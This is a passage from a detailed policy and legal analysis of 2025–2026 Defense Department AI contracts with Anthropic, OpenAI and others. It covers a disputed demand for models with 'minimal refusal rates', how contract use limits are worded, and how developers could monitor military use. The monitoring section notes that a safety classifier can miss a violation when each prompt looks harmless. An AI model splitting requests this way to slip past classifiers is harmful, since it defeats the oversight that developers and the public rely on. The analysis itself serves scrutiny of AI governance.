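The passage on autonomous systems has attracted the most criticism. All four companies' contracts anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had proclaimed "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build autonomous systems for the military. She said this cast doubt on the limits they claimed to have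 placed on the department.

The passage does not establish that much, because the quoted words describe an area of application without naming a product. An autonomous system can be an unarmed drone, a supply vehicle or a program that patches computer networks. CDAO also said publicly in July 2025 that the awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision. A developer could do all of this work and still refuse to let its model select and attack targets. Goodfriend's criticism is stronger as a point about drafting. If a developer objects to autonomous weapons but signs a work statement that covers "autonomous systems" without qualification, the department can reasonably argue that the work includes weapons. The developer needs an exception in the same sentence, or a restriction in the articles that overrides it.

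### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI and the department expanded their agreement through modification P00003. The copy the government gave The Intercept lists a deliverable called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the document defines mission models as versions built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they decline few requests.

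Where this phrase appears matters as much as its wording. In a definition attached to a deliverable, it would make a low refusal rate part of the product OpenAI owed the department. The articles could still forbid domestic surveillance, but the model would be less likely to refuse a request for it, so OpenAI would have to rely on military personnel to obey the rule. If OpenAI later trained the model to refuse more, the department could say the company was no longer delivering what it had promised.

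Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean something narrower. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help prioritize targets for drone strikes, which a military customer can have lawful reasons to request. A model could answer that request and still refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. The definition fails to distinguish between these two readings. It gives no acceptable refusal rate and does not identify which requests the model should stop refusing. A developer faced with this demand could offer a maximum refusal rate on an agreed set of lawful test requests, and a list of requests that the model will always decline.

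OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document was an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the department agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a department spokesperson, said that the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if a signed contract had included the phrase until a later modification replaced it.

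Other evidence also suggests that the copy was final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only executed documents and no drafts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, both parties recorded their agreement to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the disputed phrase was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed contract.

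Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew this confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was not sure what it was. He promised to explain how the department came to release it, but later stopped answering. Some days afterwards, the lawyer said that it "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. No corrected P00003 appears to have become public since.

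OpenAI's account is plausible. Negotiators often exchange several drafts under one modification number, and an official could have sent the wrong file. The February 6 signatures do not rule this out, because they are in a separate document and may refer to a different text. But the government's lawyer could have checked the document before confirming it. Neither OpenAI nor the department has supplied the signed version, and until one of them does, outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase was ever in force.

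Whichever version is right, other developers should expect similar requests, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language. They can avoid the uncertainty about the signatures if both parties sign the full text of each modification or identify the attached text by its date and number of pages.

### What the redactions conceal

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed another modification that allowed the department to use its models on classified networks. This modification is P00004 if no others came in between. It contains the same heading on the testing and refinement of mission models, but the government redacted everything under it, so the public can't tell from the released documents whether the final text mentions refusals.

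Under one new clause that is readable, OpenAI will place its engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field. Biddle did not report a similar clause for the other three companies. Engineers in these posts might notice a prohibited use that the company could not detect from its offices. But their job under the clause is to make the system work, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their employer what they saw. If a developer wants its engineers to report violations, the agreement should say so and name a company official with the necessary security clearance to receive the reports.

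The February 27 modification also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of the military, the department's supervision of OpenAI, or human review of the model's output. Only the first would help OpenAI enforce a restriction on use.

Biddle reported that the released xAI and Google papers contain no such section. OpenAI's section is in a contract for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the other two companies' classified-network contracts, which may have an identical section or none. The comparison therefore does not show that xAI and Google accepted weaker oversight.

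The redactions also prevent readers from comparing OpenAI's public statements with the text it signed. The company has published some of its clauses on use, and Evans said that the signed agreement reflects its bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Days after signing the February 27 document, OpenAI and the department agreed to strengthen the wording on surveillance, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that they had not yet formally signed the change. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes the added language. To confirm that this language binds the department, a reader would need the signed modification, including any other terms, as well as a complete copy of the original document.

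It is also unclear whether the original 2025 agreements included the companies' usage policies. OpenAI had announced that its policies would apply, but The Intercept's reports on the documents quote no clause that incorporates any company's policy. The redacted parts could contain one.

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify redacting the new deliverables. Developers have some control over the confidentiality claim, because they can ask for an article stating that the terms on use, monitoring and termination are not confidential business information and that either party may publish them. GSA's standard clause already treats commercial licence agreements this way. The department could still withhold classified passages, but a company with this article could publish the exact safety terms behind its announcements if it kept them in an unclassified part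 of the agreement.

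## Writing limits on use

A developer that gets a restriction into the contract still has to word it. The restriction can name the conduct it forbids, or it can cite existing laws and leave the department to apply them. It can cover only deliberate acts or accidental ones too, and it can stay fixed or change whenever the law does. Each choice affects whether the developer could later show that the department broke the agreement.

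### Four texts compared

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI tools. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which apply whether or not the use is legal.

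OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, by contrast, begins by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow mostly refer to existing law and policy. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". When the department handles private information for intelligence work, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence activities) and its own directives. The department also may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of private information about U.S. persons, a limit that the clause ties to the same laws and directives. The term "U.S. persons" legally includes citizens and permanent residents.

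On March 2, OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The second states the department's understanding that this limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with commercially bought personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

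A bare "any lawful use" clause has none of these limits.

| | Anthropic's two exceptions | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, with the March 2 amendment | Bare "any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals | Anything the law allows |
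| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Same as February | Anything the law allows |
| What the parties would argue about | Whether the conduct fits the description | Whether the department followed the cited laws and policies | Whether the surveillance was domestic and intentional, and whether the ban goes further than the law | Whether the use was lawful |
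| Effect if the law changes | None | OpenAI says none, but the published wording leaves doubt | Same doubt | The permitted uses change too |
| Analysis of purchased location data | Banned if it amounts to mass surveillance | Probably allowed | Banned if it deliberately tracks Americans | Allowed if the department considers it lawful |

A weapons limit that refers to policy can leave a lot open. OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract bans this only where some rule requires human control. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), citing an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains that this standard does not require a person to control the weapon manually.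 For example, a commander could study an area and decide to send in a weapon that then operates autonomously.

If the department wanted a model to choose targets for such a weapon, Anthropic's exception would forbid it. Under OpenAI's text, the department could argue that the ban does not apply because its own policy requires human judgment but not human control. The directive also lets the deputy secretary waive its requirements for an urgent military need. OpenAI says its model could not power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because the agreement covers only cloud deployment. That protection comes from the technical arrangement, and the restriction's wording adds little to it.

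### Who interprets the words

Under all four texts, the department interprets the limit first, because its personnel decide what to ask the model and its lawyers advise them. The limit's wording determines what a developer that disagreed would have to prove. Anthropic would have to show that a program was mass surveillance, which is largely a question of fact. A developer with an "any lawful use" clause would have to show that the program was illegal, which means arguing constitutional and intelligence law against the government.

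Tillipman sees this as the main difference between the two companies' approaches. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined similar limits through legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. She noted that the parties may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but only until the government changes its interpretation.

A developer can reduce this problem without reserving the right to decide every dispute itself. The contract could define the main terms, give two or three examples of banned and permitted uses, and name a person or panel to settle disagreements. It could also prohibit a disputed use until the dispute is settled. Otherwise, the department can continue the use until someone rules against it.

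The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" makes OpenAI's March amendment harder to interpret. It could mean that the department accepts a ban on domestic surveillance and that this ban fits with existing law. It could also mean that the department accepts the ban only as far as existing law already requires it. Tillipman found the wording unclear but thought the agreement's structure favored the narrower reading.

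A reasonable argument for the broader reading is that the department specifically agreed that the ban covers commercially acquired data. That agreement would add little if the ban only repeated the law and the law allowed the purchase. But OpenAI has said that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the department could say it was only confirming its view of the law. A developer can avoid this dispute by replacing the phrase with "in addition to the requirements of applicable law" and adding that the ban applies even to lawful surveillance.

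The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Tillipman asked whether the ban covers only deliberate attempts to monitor Americans, or also broader tasks that incidentally produce information about particular Americans. If only the stated purpose matters, an office could comply by describing its work differently, without changing what the model produces.

She suggested two fixes. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the parties can foresee, or it could require a procedure when such results occur. For example, if a search for foreign suspects returned a profile of an American, the analyst might have to stop, restrict access to the profile and report it. With a procedure, nobody needs to prove what the analyst intended. The department is also more likely to accept this option, because an honest mistake would not breach the contract.

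### Whether the cited laws are frozen

A restriction that refers to a law can weaken if the government changes that law. OpenAI says its agreement cites the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Tillipman pointed out that the public cannot assess how this wording works without the full agreement.

The published clauses provide only limited support for OpenAI's claim. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, but only in the sentence on testing autonomous systems before deployment. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clause mentions "applicable DoD directives", which could mean whichever directives apply at the time. The years in statute names, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, identify the acts and do not exclude later amendments.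 If the agreement freezes all these rules, the language that does so is probably in the unpublished text.

This question became more pressing on June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). He ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and review it annually after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. If the new directive relaxed the requirements for human judgment, any contract limit that cites department policy without a date would become weaker too.

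A developer that wants the current version of a rule to keep applying should attach a copy to the agreement. It should also add a sentence providing that later changes can tighten the restriction but not loosen it, and that this sentence takes precedence over any clause permitting "all lawful purposes". Otherwise, the department could argue that such a clause permits any use that later becomes legal. It is often easiest to write the rule itself into the contract, for example by requiring a named human to approve each target.

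### An example: purchased location data

Suppose a security office at a military command buys location histories for two million phones from a data broker. Most of the phones belong to people in the United States. An analyst asks the model to find every phone that was near three military bases last month, work out where its owner lives and list the other places the owner regularly visits.

Under Anthropic's exception, this looks like mass surveillance of Americans, even if the office bought the data legally. The department might reply that the search produced only 300 names, too few to count as "mass". Anthropic could prevent that argument by defining "mass" to count everyone whose data the model processes, including people who do not appear in the results. But if the office asked the model to track one American, the ban on mass surveillance probably would not apply.

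Under a bare "any lawful use" clause, the office would ask its lawyers, who could argue that buying records on the open market is not a search under the Fourth Amendment and needs no warrant. To object, the developer would have to show that the lawyers were wrong. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the negotiations that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. A single location record reveals little, but a model can quickly combine millions of them into profiles of individual people.

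OpenAI's February text would probably permit the analysis as well. The department could argue that information on sale to any buyer is not "private" and that a search limited to three bases and one month is not "unconstrained". The office might also describe the work as base security, in which case the requirements for intelligence activities might not apply.

The March amendment covers this example much better. It names commercially acquired data, and an analyst who asks for people's homes and regular stops is deliberately tracking them. It also has no "mass" threshold, so it would protect a single American, whom Anthropic's exception might not cover. The remaining weakness is incidental tracking. If the office bought data from a foreign port to follow a foreign navy's sailors, and the model also profiled American visitors, the department could say it had not tracked the Americans intentionally.

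A stronger clause would combine features of both companies' texts. It could bar the department from using the model to track or profile U.S. persons without a court order, regardless of where the data came from and even if the law otherwise allows it. It could also set a procedure for handling incidental results. The department may well refuse such a clause, but the terms would be clear to both sides.

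### Exceptions granted on request

A developer can also write a broad ban and agree to consider exceptions. This suits uses that are acceptable only in some settings, such as analysing social media posts, which may be acceptable during an evacuation. It also lets the developer learn about a proposed use before deciding whether to allow it. OpenAI's arrangement for the NSA is similar, since the agency would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

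The department objects that exceptions on request give a company a say in military operations. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic's December 2025 proposals would have done this. In an email exchange that began on December 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael traded draft contract language. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Two days later, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

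A fixed exception avoids this objection. If Anthropic accepted the use of its model to help intercept incoming missiles, for example, its contract could permit missile defense from the start, and no commander would need to call the company during an attack. Exceptions on request should cover only uses that can wait. The contract should specify who may ask, which company official with a security clearance will answer, how quickly, and what happens if no answer comes in time. The parties may want different defaults for different uses, because approval by default protects the department and refusal by default protects the developer.

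Since June 2026, developers have had another reason to be cautious about this approach. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the targets as companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A developer that refuses several requests under an exceptions procedure could therefore establish such a pattern. It can reduce this risk with a provision that refusals permitted by the contract do not count as poor performance or grounds for termination, although an agency might doubt that it can accept such a term.

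### The January 2026 memo and its deadline

Hegseth tried to settle these questions in the department's favor across all its AI contracts with his January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. According to Tillipman, he gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. That period ended on July 8, 2026. He also told the department to choose models without "usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military work.

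Tillipman read this second instruction as covering not only contract language but also the refusals and filters that a developer builds into its product. On that reading, a company could accept "any lawful use" and officials could still object to its safeguards. Hegseth presented the policy as part of a drive for speed, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

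The memo matters most to developers seeking new work or an extension, because it does not change agreements that companies have already signed.

It is unclear whether the department has adopted a standard clause. As of early December 2026, five months after the deadline, no published defense regulation or contracting memo appears to contain one. The AI contracting guidance that the department issued in October covers the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" instead (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials may be using unpublished template language or negotiating the term separately in each agreement. They can obtain "all lawful purposes" without a standard clause, as they did in OpenAI's contract.

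Until a fixed text appears, a developer has some room to negotiate. It can ask the contracting officer which wording the department requires and whether that wording allows additional limits. OpenAI's agreement is a useful precedent because it combines "all lawful purposes" with specific restrictions. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### GSA's draft clause and final text

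The General Services Administration (GSA) went further than the Pentagon by publishing a standard clause, then backed away from the clause's most demanding terms. It matters to the military because the Defense Department can order AI through GSA's schedules.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused to produce an output or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company providing the model. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer could apparently have kept refusals trained into the model, but not a filter that enforced its usage policy.

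The draft clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial agreement and made the contractor responsible for the model provider's compliance. An integrator would therefore have had to obtain the same rights from the developer before selling its product. The only exception was that the parties to an individual order could agree to revise the paragraph containing the licence, so an agency that accepted a ban on surveillance could have restored it for its own order.

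GSA dropped the sweeping licence from its next draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause. GSA issued a final text in the autumn as a deviation, which let it use the clause immediately and leave formal rulemaking for later, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

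The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley wrote in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause is meant to safeguard government data in systems built on large language models. GSA planned to add it to its main schedule program on November 6. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems.

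| | March 2026 draft | Final text, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Data, use rights, neutrality and performance of AI systems | Protection of government data in language models |
| "Any lawful Government purpose" licence | Included | GSA removed it in June, and it does not seem to have returned |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for the model provider | The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or operate the model, with some exceptions |

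This change helps developers whose restrictions are already in a schedule contract. A ban on mass surveillance contradicted the licence in the March draft, but it does not obviously conflict with the final clause, which is about protecting data. However, the final clause does not give developers a right to restrict use. GSA can still reject a restriction when it negotiates the master agreement, and the Defense Department can still ask for "any lawful use" in its own contracts.

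### Who should set the limits

The department argues that decisions about military force belong to officials who answer to the public. Trump wrote in February that the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company for misjudging a war. Another concern is practical: a company might withdraw its model during an operation. Tillipman thought the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed that risk.

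This is a strong argument against letting a company approve or reject individual operations, but a weaker one against limits that both sides accept before signing, because a department that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He and the department disagreed over whether a company may sell its model for only some military uses.

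The developers' best argument is that their models are not reliable enough for some uses. Amodei told the department that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not consider it safe for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A targeting mistake could kill people, and a surveillance system might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

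Reliability cannot justify every restriction, though. A model may become accurate enough to select targets, and a highly accurate surveillance system could be more dangerous to civil liberties than a poor one. Anthropic also said that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei had written about the danger of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A developer should know which reason it is relying on before it drafts a restriction. A ban based on reliability can end once the model passes an agreed test, but if the developer would object to the use even with a perfect model, the ban should have no such condition.

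Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest in judging their own products' risks, which complicates the reliability argument. Anthropic's refusal put its own business at risk, so commercial interest does not obviously explain its judgment about Claude. But a competitor could have declared its model ready to win the work, and the department would have had the same difficulty checking that claim. Independent testing would address both cases.

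Congress has already ordered the department to do some testing. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 created a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and that the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. The required assessments cover systems with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out a powerful model that only a small unit uses.

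Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight, rather than the department and the developers settling them by contract. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can amend it without public debate. Competition also weakens any limits one company obtains. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the government wanted.

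The public may also learn less about future disputes between contractors and the department. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the department could make contractors more careful about publicizing them, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Voters and legislators would then have fewer chances to judge the terms that officials and companies negotiate.

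Tillipman is right that a statute would be a better foundation for limits that apply to every supplier. It would also change what "any lawful use" means. If Congress banned the military from analysing purchased location data about Americans without a warrant, even a developer with no restriction of its own could say that its contract did not permit that analysis. But developers negotiating now cannot rely on a law that Congress has not passed, and the executive branch would still be the first to interpret it.

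### Bills before Congress

Such limits would most likely be enacted through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, but only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). No compromise text appears to have become public by early December; the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill, H.R. 8800, but no agreed version. The provisions below are therefore proposals.

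The Senate committee's text has the more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require the department to:

- let human operators supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries that adapt;
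- track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central repository;
- keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee would still allow lethal autonomous weapons, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would therefore not replace Anthropic's exception. It would partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could help a developer whose contract relies on that phrase. The testing requirement may be hard to carry out, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the responsible office's funding by two-thirds.

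Most of this language came from a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. The committee also used parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's provision is meant to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills. Gillibrand's would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not accept that ban.

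The Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific about protecting Americans from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. A developer worried about purchased location data would probably still need its own contract clause if this version became law.

The House bill leaves more to the department, which would write most of the details and could presumably revise them later. Basumallik and colleagues report that the bill would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the humans responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

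Other provisions would affect how developers negotiate. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists one that would require competition when the department buys AI models and guard against dependence on a single vendor. This could weaken a developer's leverage, since the department could more easily replace a company that insisted on restrictions. Another would require public reporting of other transactions (OTs) on the same basis as other contracts. That would make agreements easier to find, although the public record of an award might not include its terms on use.

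On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to put strong safeguards in the final bill. Developers that sign contracts before Congress finishes the bill could add a clause that reopens negotiation of the use terms if a new statute changes what the military may do. The clause should keep the existing restrictions in force until both sides sign replacements.

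## Who sees the data and how the model is used

A developer can enforce a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons only if it can find out when the military breaks it. According to Biddle, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei said he did not know.

To enforce a restriction, a developer has to learn about a use, show that the contract forbids it, and invoke a remedy. News reports usually help only with the first step. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, so a violation would probably depend on whether a person reviewed each target. Even the prompts might not show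 that, and the command's records of who approved each strike would be better evidence.

A ban can still have some effect when the developer cannot see how the model is used, because military lawyers may tell personnel to respect a binding term. But the developer then has to trust the department, because it cannot tell whether the department is complying.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI can see

Claude Gov is Anthropic's version of its model for national security customers. Anthropic does not see the prompts that the military gives the model or the risk scores that a monitoring program records for those prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated both facts as undisputed and noted that the program cannot block a prompt or change how the model behaves.

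Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department's counterintelligence agency had granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects, but a facility clearance does not entitle a company's staff to see any particular record. The customer decides who needs to see each record.

Anthropic's lack of access later helped it in court. Under Secretary Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. The government backed away from that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. A developer that wants more visibility should therefore ask for copies of records and avoid any connection that would let it change a running model, since such a connection would make the accusation of a "backdoor" much easier to support.

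OpenAI claims far more visibility. It says that running its own safety stack in a cloud-only deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The company also places engineers with the military and has promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

The claim is technically plausible. If every prompt passes through OpenAI's classifiers, they can flag one that asks for a profile of an American. But Claude Gov's monitor scored prompts too, and Anthropic learned nothing from it. What OpenAI learns depends on who receives the flags, whether that person can read the prompts behind them, and whom they may tell. A classifier can also miss a violation if each prompt looks harmless. For example, an analyst could ask the model to merge two tables of phone identifiers without mentioning that the phones belong to Americans.

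The clauses OpenAI has published do not cover any of this. The redacted "System Oversight" section might, but OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract. OpenAI also announced that the department would convene a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and defense officials. It described the group as a forum for dialogue and did not mention any power to inspect records.

### Who controls each kind of data

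In a FAR contract for cloud services, the starting point is *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a standard clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the department's own rules to the FAR. The clause defines "government data" as anything the government creates or obtains in the course of official business, and "government-related data" as what a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or communicating government data. The latter excludes the contractor's business records and any software or algorithms that are not unique to the government's data. Contractors must include the same clause in their cloud subcontracts, including commercial ones, so it can bind a developer that sells through an integrator.

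An other transaction (OT) does not include this clause unless the parties add it. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) says officials have more freedom to negotiate intellectual property terms in OTs than in traditional contracts. The security rules for classified information still apply.

| | Usual default in a FAR contract | What an OT can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The developer may not access, use or disclose government data without specific authorization | Let named reviewers read selected records to check compliance |
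| Usage logs and risk scores | The developer may use government-related data only to run the service, unless the contracting officer approves more | List compliance checks as a permitted use, and set who keeps the logs and for how long |
| Government data for training or tuning | The developer may use it only for purposes the contract specifies | Allow tuning for one customer, ban reuse elsewhere, and decide who keeps the tuned model |
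| Test results | The department controls its own results; a commercial vendor generally keeps technical information it does not give the public | Require both sides to share results from agreed tests |
| What the prototype produces | Rights in software depend largely on who paid for it, and commercial software keeps its usual licence | Divide the rights in any way, including rights that grow over time |

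Under the default for prompts, a developer that read them to look for violations could itself break the contract.

Risk scores are harder to classify. Because the monitoring program creates them by processing prompts, they are probably government-related data, which a contractor may use only "to manage the operational environment that supports the Government data". Detecting a cyberattack clearly fits that purpose. Checking whether a command obeys a usage policy may not, although a developer could argue that monitoring for misuse is a normal part of running a cloud model. The contracting officer can approve other uses in writing, so the developer should ask for approval before the service starts.

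If a developer tunes a model on government records, the department could argue that the new weights are government-related data. The developer might then have to deliver them to the contracting officer and dispose of its own copy as the contract directs. The developer could reply that the weights are software it licenses separately, but the clause does not mention AI models. An OT should specify who holds the tuned weights, whether the developer may reuse them, and what happens to them when the work ends.

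Test results matter most to a developer whose restrictions depend on reliability. Each new Claude model must pass tests before operational use, but Anthropic does not run or supervise them and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. Sharing the results would give both sides the same evidence. Anthropic would want to cite the results in support of its ban on autonomous weapons if Claude often confused civilian and military vehicles, and the department would want to use them to argue for an exception if Claude performed well.

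The department may also want the developer's own tests. DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026) generally bars the department from requiring a commercial software vendor to hand over technical information, so it would have to negotiate for the tests. A developer may worry that its findings about a model's weaknesses will become public. When a company submits technical information to seek an OT, federal law exempts that information from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for five years. The developer should negotiate separate confidentiality terms for tests it delivers later.

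OTs depart furthest from the usual rules on inventions and software. The Bayh-Dole Act, which governs patents on many federally funded inventions, does not apply to them, and DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) still lists them as an exception. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2018), since replaced by the 2023 guide, advised the parties to compare business plans at one, three and five years before dividing the rights. It also suggested that the government's rights could expand automatically after a set period.

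The 2018 guide advised officials to consider additional rights for the government if the company is unable or refuses to continue. A clause like this could undermine a safety term. If a developer withdrew because the military had used its model for mass surveillance, the clause might let the government keep and modify the software the developer was trying to withdraw. The 2023 guide similarly lists software and licence rights among the remedies the government might receive after a termination. A developer should make sure that such clauses exclude any withdrawal the agreement permits.

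### Four ways to check on use

Aggregate reporting reveals the least. The department could tell the developer each quarter how many prompts scored above a risk threshold, grouped by type of task. Security officials can object that even totals reveal operations, since a sudden rise in questions about one country's air defenses could alert an adversary who obtained the report. To reduce that risk, the department could delay the figures, combine those from several commands, and send them only to a cleared official at the developer.

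Totals cannot prove a violation, but an unexplained increase gives the developer a reason to ask for more detail. Regular reports also make it less likely that the developer will have to ask about a particular operation, the kind of question that caused trouble for Anthropic after the Maduro raid.

The developer would learn much more if its own employees, with security clearances, read a sample of prompts and outputs inside a government facility. The department can object that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets their work requires. It might also worry that reviewers would interfere in an operation they disliked. The agreement can address these concerns by making the review part of the reviewers' official duties, limiting the sample and covering only operations that have ended.

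Deciding what reviewers may do with a finding is harder, because secrecy rules limit whom they can tell. Engineers posted to a command face the same problem. The agreement should let reviewers send an unclassified notice that identifies the broken term without describing the operation. Reviewers may also hesitate to report a customer that brings their employer a lot of money.

If the government holds the logs and the developer has the right to audit them, sensitive material stays inside government systems. The department would store complete records for an agreed period, and the developer could have a cleared auditor examine them on a schedule or after a warning sign. The DFARS cloud clause already gives the government a similar right over contractors, including access to their data, staff and facilities. The department might object that a large archive of prompts would attract spies, but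 the additional risk is probably modest because it needs many of these records for its own investigations. It might also object that audits would distract personnel, but the agreement can limit how often they take place.

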